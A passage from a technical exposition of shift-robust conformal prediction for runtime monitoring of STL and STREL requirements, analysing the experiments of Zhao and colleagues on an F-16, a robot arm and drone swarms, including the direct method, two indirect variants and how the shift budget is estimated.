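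| Test runs per repetition | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Budget $\epsilon$ | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.172 |
| Rank without correction | 1601 | 1201 | 401 |
| Rank with correction | 1885 | 1278 | 487 |
| Lowest coverage without correction | 0.658 | 0.749 | 0.628 |

The ranks and the last row follow from the formulas for total variation. The last row gives the lowest average coverage possible under a shift within the budget if the engineer uses the ordinary quantile. With the robust quantile, this minimum is 0.8 in all three experiments.

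For the F-16, only the corrected bound reached the target of 0.8. The noise is independent from step to step, so no network can predict it, and the LSTM can at best learn the recorded flight path. The result is consistent with the simplified calculation for a level path and five uncertain heights.

The robot arm is a Franka manipulator in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a physics simulator. It picks up a small box, carries it past a human inspector and puts it down at a target. With $p$ for the box's position, $s$ for its speed, $g$ for the target and $h$ for the inspector's position, the formula is

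$$F(\|p-g\|\leq 0.2)\ \wedge\ F(\|p-h\|\leq 0.9)\ \wedge\ G\big(\|p-h\|<0.9\Rightarrow s\leq 0.6\big),$$

where all intervals run from 0 to 916. The box has to reach the target and come near the inspector at some time, and it must move slowly whenever it is near the inspector. The forecast covers more than half of the run, which makes this a much harder prediction problem than five heights.

Zhao and colleagues plot the coverage of both bounds for the arm as histograms and don't state averages. They say the ordinary bound can't deal with the shift, but a budget of 0.051 limits the loss of coverage to about five percentage points. They kept only runs in which the box ended within 0.3 of the target and discarded failed grasps. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the bounds would perform when a deployed arm drops the box, one of the failures a monitor should catch.

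The drones fly in Swarmlab, a simulator for drone swarms. Five drones start at random positions in a cube with sides of 20, and fly past 14 fixed obstacles. The control algorithm keeps each drone at a constant distance from its neighbours and makes the group follow a reference speed. The formula concerns only the first drone:

$$G_{[0,120]}\big(z\geq 10\,\wedge\, d\geq 18.75\big)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,120]}(x\geq 600).$$

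$z$ is the drone's height, $d$ is its horizontal distance to the nearest obstacle centre, measured along the coordinate with the larger difference, and $x$ is its position along the course. At speed 5.9, a drone covers about 10 fewer units over a 600-unit course. A network trained on faster swarms will tend to place it too far ahead, which increases the score. The coverage of the corrected bound was centred above 0.8, while the ordinary bound, with its smaller quantile, did not account for the change in speed. Only 13 of the 500 calibration scores rank above the robust quantile, so the correction is close to its limit and a few extreme runs determine the bound.

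The 50 repetitions for the arm and the drones are less informative than 50 independent ones would be, because they all drew from the same stored runs. For the arm, 1734 simulator runs remained after training, so two calibration sets of 1500 shared about 1300 runs on average, and the test runs came from a pool of 934. The drones had 800 runs for calibration and 500 for testing. More repetitions would not reduce the sampling error of these pools, which at 80% coverage is about 1.6 percentage points for the arm and 2.3 for the drones. The F-16 experiment doesn't have this problem if each repetition generates new noise.

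Zhao and colleagues also applied the direct algorithm to requirements on the whole swarm, written in spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds operators for conditions that hold somewhere within a given distance of an agent. The formula keeps the requirements on the first drone and adds that, at every time, this drone must be able to reach a drone below a height of 50 through a communication route that takes at most 6 time units. The same proof applies because STREL robustness is also a measurable function of the trajectory, which now contains the positions of all drones. For five drones and an estimated budget of 0.140, the ordinary bound again had coverage below 0.8.

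## Bounding every predicate at every time step

Robustness is the end result of many minima and maxima, and the final number doesn't show which predicate or time step it came from. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this in their 2025 paper with a signal that has two components, $a$ and $b$, and the formula

$$G_{[0,5]}\,F_{[0,3]}\,(a\geq 0\wedge b\geq 0).$$

At every time from 0 to 5, both components must be simultaneously nonnegative at some point within the next three steps. The example signal has robustness −1, but an engineer can't tell from that number whether $a$ or $b$ caused the violation or when it happened. The engineer has to look at the signal to see that $a$ is negative at times 0 through 3, so the requirement already fails at time 0.

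The direct algorithm has the same problem, and the engineer can't inspect the future part of the signal either. If the bound for the robot arm is negative, the arm may be about to miss its target or to move too fast near the inspector, and these call for different responses. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also proposed an indirect method for systems without distribution shift, which bounds the future states first, then the predicates, and finally the formula. They suggest that the predicate bounds could help a system revise its plan. Zhao and colleagues developed two variants of this method that are robust to shift.

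### From predicate bounds to a formula bound

Suppose the formula contains $m$ predicates and the monitor forecasts $H$ steps beyond the current time $t$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all $mH$ pairs of a predicate $\pi$ and a future time $\tau$, and let $h_\pi$ be the predicate function of $\pi$. The method needs a lower bound $\rho^*_{\pi,\tau}$ for each pair such that

$$\text{Prob}\big(h_\pi(X_\tau)\geq\rho^*_{\pi,\tau}\ \text{ for all } (\pi,\tau)\in\mathcal{P}\big)\geq 1-\delta.$$

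Because "for all" is inside the probability, every bound holds at once in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of flights. A separate $1-\delta$ guarantee for each bound would be much weaker. With 4 predicates, 70 steps and $\delta = 0.2$, it would allow an average of up to 56 of the 280 bounds to fail per flight.

The formula must also be in positive normal form, which means that it contains no negations. Any bounded formula can be put in this form by pushing each negation inwards. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", "not always" becomes "eventually not", and a negated predicate with function $h$ becomes a new predicate with function $-h$. The rewriting leaves the robustness unchanged, because flipping the sign turns a minimum into a maximum. The speed rule for the robot arm, "if the box is within 0.9 of the inspector, its speed is at most 0.6", becomes "the distance is at least 0.9 or the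 speed is at most 0.6". "Or" and "always" now count as basic operators, since their earlier definitions used negation.

The formula bound $\bar\rho$ follows the ordinary robustness rules, except at the predicates:

$$\bar\rho^{\pi}(\tau)=\begin{cases}h_\pi(X_\tau) & \text{if } \tau\leq t\\ \rho^*_{\pi,\tau} & \text{if } \tau>t.\end{cases}$$

The monitor uses exact values for the observed states and bounds for the future ones.

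The result is a valid bound on any trajectory for which all the predicate bounds hold. On such a trajectory, each predicate's true value is at least the bound used in the recursion. If $a\geq a'$ and $b\geq b'$, then $\min(a,b)\geq\min(a',b')$, because the left side is either $a$ or $b$, and both are at least $\min(a',b')$. The same inequality holds for the maximum. The remaining operators combine finitely many minima and maxima, so the inequality passes from each subformula to the one that contains it, up to $\phi$ itself. Hence $\rho^\phi(X,\tau_0)\geq\bar\rho^\phi(\tau_0)$ on every such trajectory, and these trajectories occur with probability at least $1-\delta$. Negation would break the induction, because it turns a lower bound into an upper one.

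Deriving the formula's bound from the predicate bounds adds no failure probability. One set of predicate bounds therefore gives simultaneous bounds for every subformula, and for any other negation-free formula with the same predicates and horizon. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* uses this property to certify a family of formulas about the past from a single calibration pass. Robustness is a monotone and 1-Lipschitz function of the predicate values, so if every predicate value is off by at most $c$, the formula's robustness is off by at most $c$.

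### Variant I: a ball around each forecast

Variant I scores a calibration run by its largest scaled distance between a true and a predicted state:

$$R^{(i)}=\max_{t<\tau\leq t+H}\ \frac{\|X^{(i)}_\tau-\hat X^{(i)}_\tau\|}{\alpha_\tau}.$$

The constants $\alpha_\tau>0$ put the errors at different steps on a common scale. The score is a measurable function of the trajectory, so the shift budget applies to it just as it does to the direct score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every future state lies within $\tilde C\alpha_\tau$ of its forecast, at all $H$ steps together. The predicate bound is then the smallest value of the predicate function in the ball:

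$$\rho^*_{\pi,\tau}=\inf\big\{h_\pi(\zeta) : \|\zeta-\hat X_\tau\|\leq\tilde C\alpha_\tau\big\}.$$

For a convex function, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin, a standard solver finds this minimum efficiently. For other functions, Lindemann and colleagues replace the minimum with the lower bound $h_\pi(\hat X_\tau)-L\,\tilde C\alpha_\tau$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h_\pi$. They give $L=1$ for the distance between two agents, which is correct under the Euclidean norm if one agent's position is known. If both positions are uncertain, moving each agent one metre towards the other changes the distance by 2 metres but the joint state by only $\sqrt2$ metres. The constant is therefore $\sqrt2$, and a bound calculated with $L=1$ can be too high.

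The original indirect method has no scaling constants and computes a separate quantile at each step with failure probability $\delta/H$. In the F-16 test by Lindemann and colleagues, with 200 steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and 5680 calibration flights, the quantile's rank is 5680, so the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. Even a total variation budget of 0.0001 would have made all the radii infinite. A single score over the whole horizon avoids this problem.

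### Why the constants need their own data

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha_\tau$ to the largest error at step $\tau$ over a set of simulator runs. These runs must be separate from the calibration set but may be the ones used to train the predictor.

Suppose the constants came from the calibration set instead, with $K=19$, $\delta=0.05$ and no shift. The bound is the 19th smallest score, which is the largest, and it equals 1 because $\alpha_\tau$ is the largest calibration error at each step $\tau$. A new run is covered only if its error is not the largest of the 20 errors at any step. The probability of this is 0.95 for one step and $0.95^{13}=0.51$ for 13 steps with independent errors. The constants depend on the calibration runs but not on the new run, so the 20 scores are no longer exchangeable.

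Computing the constants from training runs is valid, but a network usually makes smaller errors on those runs than on new ones. The constants may then be too small, more so at some steps than at others. The guarantee still holds because $\tilde C$ grows to compensate, but some balls will be larger than necessary. A single outlier run in the additional set similarly inflates the radius at its worst step for every later flight.

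### Variant II: errors of the predicates

A drone that flies 5 metres further than forecast is no lower for it, yet in Variant I such an error widens the ball in every direction and lowers the bound on height. Variant II scores the predicate values directly:

$$R^{(i)}=\max_{(\pi,\tau)\in\mathcal{P}}\ \frac{h_\pi(\hat X^{(i)}_\tau)-h_\pi(X^{(i)}_\tau)}{\alpha_{\pi,\tau}}.$$

The constant $\alpha_{\pi,\tau}$ is the largest absolute error of predicate $\pi$ at time $\tau$ in the additional runs. The bound is

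$$\rho^*_{\pi,\tau}=h_\pi(\hat X_\tau)-\tilde C\,\alpha_{\pi,\tau},$$

and it follows by rearranging the inequality $R\leq\tilde C$. There is nothing to minimise at runtime. Since the numerator has a sign, only forecasts that were too optimistic raise the score. The division also removes the units, whereas the norm in Variant I may add squared feet to squared metres per second.

With Variant I, an engineer can monitor a new requirement over the same horizon without recalibrating, because the calibration uses the states and the horizon but no predicates. Variant II needs new constants and a new quantile for each new predicate.

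### A formula with two predicates and two steps

A drone has a position $x$ along its course and a height $z$, both in metres. Over the next two steps it must stay at least 10 metres high and reach $x = 20$ at some time:

$$\phi=G_{[1,2]}(z\geq 10)\wedge F_{[1,2]}(x\geq 20).$$

This example uses $\delta = 0.4$ and a total variation budget of 0.15, which are far too lax for a real drone but keep the calibration set small. The required simulator coverage is 0.75. With three calibration runs, the rank is $4\times 0.75=3$, so the robust quantile is the largest score.

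Suppose the additional runs gave $\alpha_1=2$ and $\alpha_2=4$ for the distance between true and predicted position, and that the corresponding values for the predicates were 2 and 4 for $x$, and 0.5 and 1 for $z$. The table shows the forecast minus the true value for each calibration run.

| Run | $x$, time 1 | $x$, time 2 | $z$, time 1 | $z$, time 2 | Score, Variant I | Score, Variant II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
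| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −4.8 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.975 | 0.9 |

In run 2, for example, the distance at time 2 is $\sqrt{4.8^2+1.4^2}=5$, so the Variant I score is $5/4=1.25$. In Variant II, the two errors at time 2 are negative and don't count, so the score comes from the height at time 1 and is $0.5/0.5=1$.

The robust quantile is therefore 1.25 for Variant I and 1.0 for Variant II. Variant I's balls have a radius of 2.5 metres at time 1 and 5 metres at time 2. Variant II subtracts 2 metres from $x$ and 0.5 metres from $z$ at time 1, and 4 metres from $x$ and 1 metre from $z$ at time 2. The deployed drone's forecast is $x=17$, $z=13$ at time 1 and $x=26$, $z=14$ at time 2.

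| | Forecast | Bound, Variant I | Bound, Variant II |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z-10$, time 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| $z-10$, time 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| $x-20$, time 1 | −3 | −5.5 | −5 |
| $x-20$, time 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole formula | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Variant II's verdict is "safe", while Variant I's is inconclusive. The difference comes mostly from run 2, in which the drone flew further and higher than forecast. Neither error brings the drone closer to violating the requirement, but together they determine the radius that Variant I subtracts from the height. If the calibration runs had the same forecasts as the deployed drone, the direct scores would be 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6, and the direct bound would be 2.4.

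The engineer can find the cause of the inconclusive verdict by tracing the minima and maxima from the formula bound back to the predicate bounds. The formula bound of −1 comes from the height at time 2. The bound of −5.5 for $x$ at time 1 is much lower but doesn't affect the formula bound, because "eventually" needs only one arrival and the bound for $x$ at time 2 is positive. A negative predicate bound therefore doesn't always make the formula bound negative.

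It also doesn't prove that the predicate will be false, since it is only a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring $\neg\phi$ to find predicates that the system will probably violate. With Variant I, the engineer can find these predicates using the same balls. The largest $x$ in the ball at time 1 is 19.5, so whenever the balls contain the true states, the drone has not arrived by time 1. Computing this upper bound doesn't increase the failure probability.

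### Measured coverage

Zhao and colleagues tested both variants on the F-16, the robot arm and the drones with $\delta = 0.2$ and 50 repetitions, as they did for the direct algorithm.

For the F-16, with five uncertain heights and the same budget of 0.142, both variants reached the target coverage of 0.8. The uncorrected versions, which ignore the shift, also reached it because the indirect bounds are already more conservative than the direct one. Variant II had lower coverage than Variant I, so its bounds were less conservative.

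The level path from the earlier calculations shows where this slack can come from. Variant I bounds errors in both directions, so at 3 feet of noise its uncorrected radius is 6.1 feet, compared with 5.1 feet for the direct bound. Under 3.5 feet of noise, the height stays above Variant I's lower bound in 81% of flights, while the direct bound covers 69%. Variant II has no slack on a level path, because with equal constants its score is the same as the direct one. But if the aircraft descends steeply and only the last height matters, Variant II still subtracts the 5.1 feet needed for all five steps, and coverage under the wider noise is 93%. The real flight path isn't level, so this effect probably raises its uncorrected coverage.

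An engineer can't rely on that slack in general, since it depends on the formula and the path. The F-16 result also gives little evidence that the corrected quantile matters for these variants, because both versions pass.

For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues reduced each run from 917 time steps to 25, to limit the number of minimisations in Variant I. The monitor runs at step 11 and forecasts 13 steps. The budget of 0.076 raises the rank from 1201 to 1315 of 1500 scores. Both variants covered more than 80% of test runs and gave higher robustness bounds than the original indirect method. But the shortened runs contain only about every 38th state, so the guarantee for the speed limit near the inspector does not cover the steps in between.

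In the five-drone case, the formula involved only the first drone, the budget was 0.172, and the forecast covered 70 steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore used only the first drone's position error in the Variant I score. They report coverage above 0.8 for all the interpretable versions, in a comparison that included uncorrected quantiles. The original indirect method would again have used the largest of the 500 errors at every step.

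### Teams of agents

STL can express a condition on one drone or on the distance between two, but it cannot express that a drone can pass a message to the ground through other drones. In 2017, Ezio Bartocci, Luca Bortolussi and two colleagues introduced STREL, the logic used in the earlier swarm formula, to express such requirements. A STREL formula holds or fails for a particular agent at a particular time.

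The agents form a graph. At each time, a weight function uses the states of any two agents to compute the weight of the link between them. The weight could be the Euclidean distance, for example, and it is infinite if the agents can't communicate. A forecast of the agents' positions is then also a forecast of the graph. A route is a sequence of linked agents, and its length is the sum of its link weights.

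STREL adds two operators to STL:

- Reach, $\psi'\,R_{[d_1,d_2]}\,\psi''$, is the spatial counterpart of "until". It holds for an agent if some route of length between $d_1$ and $d_2$ leads to an agent that satisfies $\psi''$, and every agent before it on the route satisfies $\psi'$.
- Escape, $\mathcal{E}_{[d_1,d_2]}\,\psi'$, holds if a route on which every agent satisfies $\psi'$ leads to an agent whose shortest distance from the start is between $d_1$ and $d_2$. A long detour that ends nearby therefore doesn't count as an escape.

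The robustness of "reach" is the largest value over all permitted routes and end points, where a route's value is the lowest robustness among its requirements. "Escape" works the same way. If $\psi'$ is True, "reach" becomes "somewhere", which means that some agent within the given distance satisfies $\psi''$.

In an example by Zhao and colleagues, four robots stand at (0,0), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,3). Two robots have a link of weight 1 if they are at most 2 apart, and the predicate requires the second coordinate to be at least 1.5. The robots' predicate values are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, in that order. Robot 3 fails the predicate but is linked to robots 2 and 4. The formula "somewhere within one link" therefore has robustness 1.5 for robot 3, which is robot 4's value.

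The monitor uses the same scores with an added index for the agent. Variant I takes the maximum over all future times and all agents $l$, with a constant $\alpha_{\tau,l}$ for each pair of time and agent. Variant II takes the maximum over predicates, times and agents. The monitor is centralised, so it needs the current state of every agent.

However, a monitor for STREL that calculates the links from the forecast can return a formula bound that is too high even when every predicate bound holds. Zhao and colleagues state that if one trajectory's predicate values are all at least as high as another's, the formula's robustness is too, and they omit the proof. This is true for STL, but in STREL the links also depend on the states. If robot 4 moves from (2,3) to (2,3.1), its predicate value rises to 1.6 and no other value changes. But its distance to robot 3 is now 2.1, so the link disappears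 and the robustness of "somewhere within one link" falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

For Variant I, the engineer can fix this without new calibration. The balls also limit the distance between two agents to at most the predicted distance plus the two radii. If the monitor uses these largest distances for the links, every route it accepts also exists in the true graph, and the bound is valid for operators with only an upper distance limit. A lower limit requires the smallest possible distances as well. For Variant II, the score must include the errors of the link costs. The direct method doesn't have this problem, because its score compares the robustness of the complete formula.

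In the drone experiment, drone 2 can communicate with every other drone in both directions. A link takes 0.2 time units per unit of distance, so a route that takes at most 6 time units is at most 30 distance units long. The table lists the budgets and the ranks and score sizes they give with 500 calibration runs and 70 forecast steps.

| | 5 drones | 7 drones | 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (total variation) | 0.140 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
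| Rank with correction | 471 | 440 | 474 |
| Errors in each Variant I score | 350 | 490 | 700 |
| Errors in each Variant II score | 1400 | 1960 | 2800 |

The budget doesn't grow steadily with the number of drones, so larger teams don't necessarily need a larger correction. But their scores take the maximum over more errors. For ten drones, the formula evaluates the predicates behind only 910 of the 2800 errors in the Variant II score, since only the first drone has to reach the goal and avoid obstacles. Leaving out the other errors would lower the scores or leave them unchanged, and the guarantee would still hold.

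With five drones, both variants again had coverage above 0.8. Zhao and colleagues then compared three predictors in one experiment each, with $\delta = 0.3$ (a 70% coverage target), a budget of 0.217 and 100 test runs. The direct method covered 78% of runs with the LSTM, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. The 69% is within sampling error of the target. Both variants covered every test run with all three predictors, so their bounds were much lower than a 70% guarantee requires. The transformer was the least accurate predictor and gave the loosest bounds with every method.

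### Computing times

Zhao and colleagues measured how many seconds it took to calibrate on 500 runs and to process one test run, excluding forecasting time. The test times include computing both the ordinary and the robust bound.

| Method | Calibration, 5 drones | 7 drones | 10 drones | Test run, 5 drones | 7 drones | 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.6 | 32.2 | 47.0 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
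| Variant I | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 3.14 | 4.95 | 7.83 |
| Variant II | 11.4 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 0.091 | 0.129 | 0.186 |

The direct method calibrates slowly because it evaluates the whole formula twice for each calibration run, once on the forecast and once on the true trajectory. Variant I only compares positions during calibration, but at runtime it has to solve a minimisation problem for every predicate, future time and agent, up to 1400 problems for five drones. Variant II doesn't solve these minimisation problems, but it has to evaluate every predicate during calibration. Computing the constants takes additional time, at most 0.1 seconds for Variant I and between 4.6 and 9.2 seconds for Variant II.

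Calibration happens before deployment, so the test times matter more. Each Variant I test time covers two bounds, so a single bound takes about half as long, or 1.6 to 3.9 seconds. That is too slow for many vehicles, but much of that time could be avoided in these experiments. The height and progress predicates are linear, so their minimum over a ball is the forecast value minus the radius. The distance to the nearest obstacle changes by at most one metre for each metre the drone moves, so subtracting the radius gives a valid bound for it too. The robot arm's predicates have the same property. With this shortcut, Variant I would need one subtraction per predicate, as Variant II does, and the arm's runs could have kept all 917 steps.

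## Choosing the size of the shift budget

Every guarantee so far assumes a value for the budget $\epsilon$. An engineer can derive this value from known differences between the simulator and the deployed system, estimate it from deployment runs or from the variation within the simulator runs, or treat it as a design parameter. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from deployment runs. The shifts in their F-16 and robot arm experiments are simple enough that one can calculate some of the true distances, which they did not publish, and compare them with the estimates.

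### Known differences between the simulator and the deployed system

Suppose that deployment changes only the distribution of certain parameters, such as the starting position of a box, and that the deployed system responds to given parameters exactly as the simulator does. A trajectory is then the same function of the parameters and random noise in simulation and deployment. By the data processing inequality, the f-divergence between the trajectory distributions is at most the f-divergence between the parameter distributions. The engineer can calculate this bound without any deployment runs.

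For the robot arm, the total variation between the two distributions of the box's starting position is 0.0975, as calculated earlier. If nothing else differs, this is an upper bound on the total variation between the trajectory distributions. Because the starting position is part of the trajectory, it is also a lower bound, so the total variation is exactly 0.0975. From simulated runs, Zhao and colleagues estimated the total variation between the score distributions as 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect one. Both estimates are below 0.0975, which the true value for any score cannot exceed.

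This calculation covers all runs, but they kept only those in which the box ended near its target. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two trajectory distributions and $A$ the event of success, and suppose $P(A)\geq Q(A)$. For any event $B$ among the successful runs,

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}-\frac{Q(B)}{Q(A)}\ \leq\ \frac{P(B)-Q(B)}{P(A)}.$$

The total variation distance between the distributions of successful runs in the two settings is therefore at most 0.0975 divided by the larger success probability. If 95% of grasps succeed in one of the settings, the budget is 0.103.

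A budget derived this way is valid for every formula, predictor and score, but it only includes the differences the engineer knows about. A real arm would also have different friction, motor delays and sensor errors, and each of these increases the budget required. If the parameters are independent, the total variation distance between their joint distributions is at most the sum of the distances for each parameter. Ten parameters that each shift by 0.03 could therefore require a budget of almost 0.3, which is too large for a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.2.

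### Budgets on trajectories and budgets on scores

The derived budget becomes very large when a change affects every time step, as the F-16 noise does. A quick lower bound uses the overlap of two densities, $\int\sqrt{p\,q}$, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no outcomes. The total variation is at least 1 minus the overlap, and the overlaps of independent steps multiply. For one height with noise of 3 or 3.5 feet, the overlap is

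$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 3\cdot 3.5}{3^2+3.5^2}} = 0.994.$$

Over 106 heights it falls to 0.53, so the total variation between trajectories is at least 0.47.

The exact total variation of 0.74 in the earlier comparison comes from the likelihood ratio between deployed and simulated flights. Because the noise is independent and normal, this ratio depends only on the sum of the squared deviations from the recorded path. The wider deployment noise is the more likely explanation when this sum exceeds about 1109 square feet. A simulated flight stays below that value with probability 0.88 and a deployed flight with probability 0.14, and the total variation is the difference between these probabilities.

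The table compares this with smaller parts of the same flight. The score values assume that the network forecasts the recorded path perfectly and that the scaling constants of Variant I are equal. The direct score also assumes a level path.

| What the engineer compares | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Direct score, five uncertain heights | 0.12 |
| Variant I score, five uncertain heights | 0.17 |
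| The last five heights | 0.19 |
| All 106 heights | 0.74 |

Zhao and colleagues used a budget of 0.142 for all three scores. A total variation budget must be smaller than $\delta$, so a budget of 0.74, the value for whole trajectories, would make the monitor useless. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trajectories is 2.8, and a finite bound under that budget would require about 15 million calibration flights.

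A budget of 0.142 on the whole trajectory allows the noise to rise from 3 feet to only about 3.07 feet.

An engineer can reduce the budget by leaving out the parts of the trajectory that don't affect the score. If the forecast never changes and the formula concerns only the last five heights, the budget only has to cover those. The Kullback-Leibler divergence for these five heights is 0.13, which the engineer can calculate from the two noise levels alone. It gives rank 1896 of 2000, 11 places above the rank for the published estimate. If the network uses earlier heights in its forecast, the score depends on them too, and the budget has to cover them.

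Score budgets are smaller than trajectory budgets, but each applies to only one score. In the drone experiments of the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, score budgets range from 0.077 to 0.217, depending on the formula, the number of drones and the choice of predictors. If the starting positions and the reference speed determine a flight almost completely, the total variation between the trajectory distributions is close to 1, because the speed can be inferred from the recorded trajectory. In that case only a score budget is useful, and the engineer has to estimate it again after retraining the network or changing the formula, because either one changes the score.

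### The published estimate

For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated the budget as follows:

1. Pick 800 runs at random from the simulator and 800 from the deployment distribution.
2. Compute the score of every run, separately for the direct method, Variant I and Variant II.
3. For each score, estimate the two probability densities with a Gaussian kernel. This method replaces each data point by a narrow normal curve and averages the curves.
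4. Calculate half the area between the two density curves by numerical integration.
5. Take the largest of the three results as $\epsilon$.

The F-16 estimate used 1000 runs on each side, and the 2025 paper applies the same procedure to the drones. Both papers state that the estimate is meant to validate the algorithms. This is reasonable, because testing the theorem requires a case in which its assumption holds at least approximately. But an engineer who relies on the guarantee needs the budget to be an upper bound on the shift, and a kernel estimate can be too high or too low.

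Random sampling makes the estimated shift too high. The area between two density curves can't be negative, so even two samples from the same distribution give a positive estimate. For normally distributed scores, 800 runs on each side, and a common default kernel width of 0.26 standard deviations, the estimate averages about 0.04 when there is no shift. The largest of three such estimates averages even higher. The published value of 0.051 for the arm is therefore hard to distinguish from no shift.

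The smoothing makes the estimate too low, because it blurs any difference narrower than the kernel. For an extreme example, suppose the deployed aircraft's altimeter rounds heights to the nearest hundredth of a foot and the simulator doesn't round. The lowest height of a deployed flight then always lies on a grid that simulated flights miss with probability 1, so the total variation between the two distributions is 1, but the kernel estimate would be close to zero. Here the estimate is a better guide to the lost coverage than the true total variation is, since rounding hardly changes coverage. But the example also shows that no finite sample can give an upper bound on total variation unless the engineer assumes that the densities are smooth.

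The F-16 budget of 0.142 may have been too low for the Variant I score, whose total variation is 0.17 with a perfect forecast. A real network makes errors of its own, which reduce the total variation if they are similar under both noise levels, so 0.142 could still be large enough. Coverage in the experiment was above the target either way, since Variant I reached the target even with the uncorrected quantile.

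The robot arm experiment also reuses its data. The 800 deployment runs used to estimate the shift and the 200 test runs in each repetition come from the same pool of 934, so on average about 86% of the test runs had already helped to set the budget. The simulator pool of 1926 runs includes the 192 used to train the network. If the 800 simulator runs were sampled at random from the whole pool, about 80 of them were training runs. A network's errors are usually smaller on its training runs, which would make the measured shift slightly larger than the real one.

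Hashemi and colleagues note that the shift is usually unknown beforehand but can be estimated from data. They could check their own budget with 300,000 trajectories only because their deployed system is also a simulation. A real quadcopter would have to fly nonstop for 17 days to record that many 5-second flights.

### What deployment runs can establish

Coverage depends on less than the total variation. Let $F_0(c)$ be the probability that a simulator score is at most $c$, and $F(c)$ the same probability in deployment. Define the largest one-sided gap as

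$$\Delta = \sup_c\,\big(F_0(c)-F(c)\big).$$

For any threshold $c$, deployment coverage $F(c)$ is at least $F_0(c)-\Delta$. If the threshold is the $m$-th smallest of $K$ calibration scores, the average of $F_0(c)$ is at least $m/(K+1)$, so average deployment coverage is at least $m/(K+1)-\Delta$. This is the total variation bound with $\Delta$ in place of $\epsilon$, so an engineer who knows $\Delta\leq\epsilon$ can use the same rank as before.

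The gap is never larger than the total variation, because total variation bounds the change in probability of every event, including "the score is at most $c$". The gap can be much smaller, though. If only one height matters, the change in the F-16 noise gives a total variation of 0.074 but a gap of 0.037. This is because the wider noise adds as many unusually high flights as unusually low ones, and only the low ones reduce coverage. Rounding to a hundredth of a foot gives a total variation of 1 and a gap close to zero.

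Unlike the total variation, the gap has an upper bound that the engineer can compute from samples without assuming smoothness. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality concerns the measured fraction of $n$ independent scores that lie at or below a threshold. It states that the probability that this fraction exceeds the true probability by more than $t$ at any threshold is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, provided that this value is at most one half. The same holds for errors in the other direction. The engineer applies it once to the simulator scores and once to the deployment scores. To be 95% confident in the result, each application may fail with probability 0.025. With 800 scores on each side,

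$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\cdot 800}} = 0.048,$$

and the true gap is at most the measured gap plus 0.096.

The table shows the published budgets plus these margins, assuming that the measured gaps equal the kernel estimates. The drone column is calculated assuming that the estimate used all 500 deployment runs and all 800 simulator runs left after training.

| | Robot arm, direct method | F-16 | Five drones, STL formula |
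|---|---|---|---|
| Published budget | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.172 |
| Runs, simulator and deployment | 800 and 800 | 1000 and 1000 | 800 and 500 |
| Margin for 95% confidence | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| Budget with margin | 0.147 | 0.228 | 0.281 |

For the arm, the margin is almost twice as large as the estimate. With $\delta = 0.2$, only the arm's monitor would still have a finite bound, because the budgets for the F-16 and the drones exceed $\delta$. The data behind the published estimates therefore do not establish a guarantee for those two systems. The study by Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 trajectories, which gives a margin of about 0.005 if they used that many on each side. Their quadcopter test with the smaller shift has an estimated total variation of 0.1445, which the margin raises to 0.1495, just below the budget of 0.15.

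Simulator runs are easy to generate, so an engineer can use enough of them to make the simulator's share of the margin almost zero. The deployment share remains, and with 800 deployment runs it is 0.043.

With 800 deployment runs, though, the engineer doesn't need a budget. Ordinary conformal prediction works on the deployment scores, because the calibration runs and the next run come from the same distribution. For the arm and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is the 641st smallest of the 800 deployment scores, and average coverage is at least 0.8 without any assumption about the simulator. Using roughly the 660th smallest score instead gives at least 80% coverage with 95% confidence over the calibration set. The network can still be trained on simulator runs, since any fixed predictor gives a valid score.

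Direct calibration also needs fewer deployment runs than estimating the budget does. A total variation budget must be smaller than $\delta$, so the margin alone must be too. Even with unlimited simulator runs and a measured gap of zero, this requires more than $\ln(20)/(2\delta^2)$ deployment runs for 95% confidence. Direct calibration at the same confidence needs only enough runs that at least one exceeds the true quantile with probability 0.95.

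| $\delta$ | Deployment runs to calibrate directly | Deployment runs to establish a budget below $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The difference arises because the inequality bounds the gap at every threshold, while the monitor uses only one. An engineer who wants to keep the simulator-based threshold can test it directly by counting the deployment scores that exceed it. At 80% coverage and 800 runs, the 95% margin for a single threshold fixed beforehand is about 0.023.

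Switching to another divergence doesn't help, because deployment samples alone can't bound the Kullback-Leibler or chi-square divergence. Suppose a fault occurs in one of a billion simulated flights and in one of a thousand deployed flights. The fault has a 0.45 probability of not appearing in 800 deployment runs, yet it adds about 1000 to the chi-square divergence. Budgets for these divergences therefore have to come from knowledge about the system.

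A few real flights can still rule out a budget. If the measured gap minus the margin exceeds the budget, the budget is too small. A smaller gap doesn't show that the budget is large enough. With 20 flights the margin is 0.27, so no result from them can confirm a budget below 0.2.

### Variation within the simulator runs

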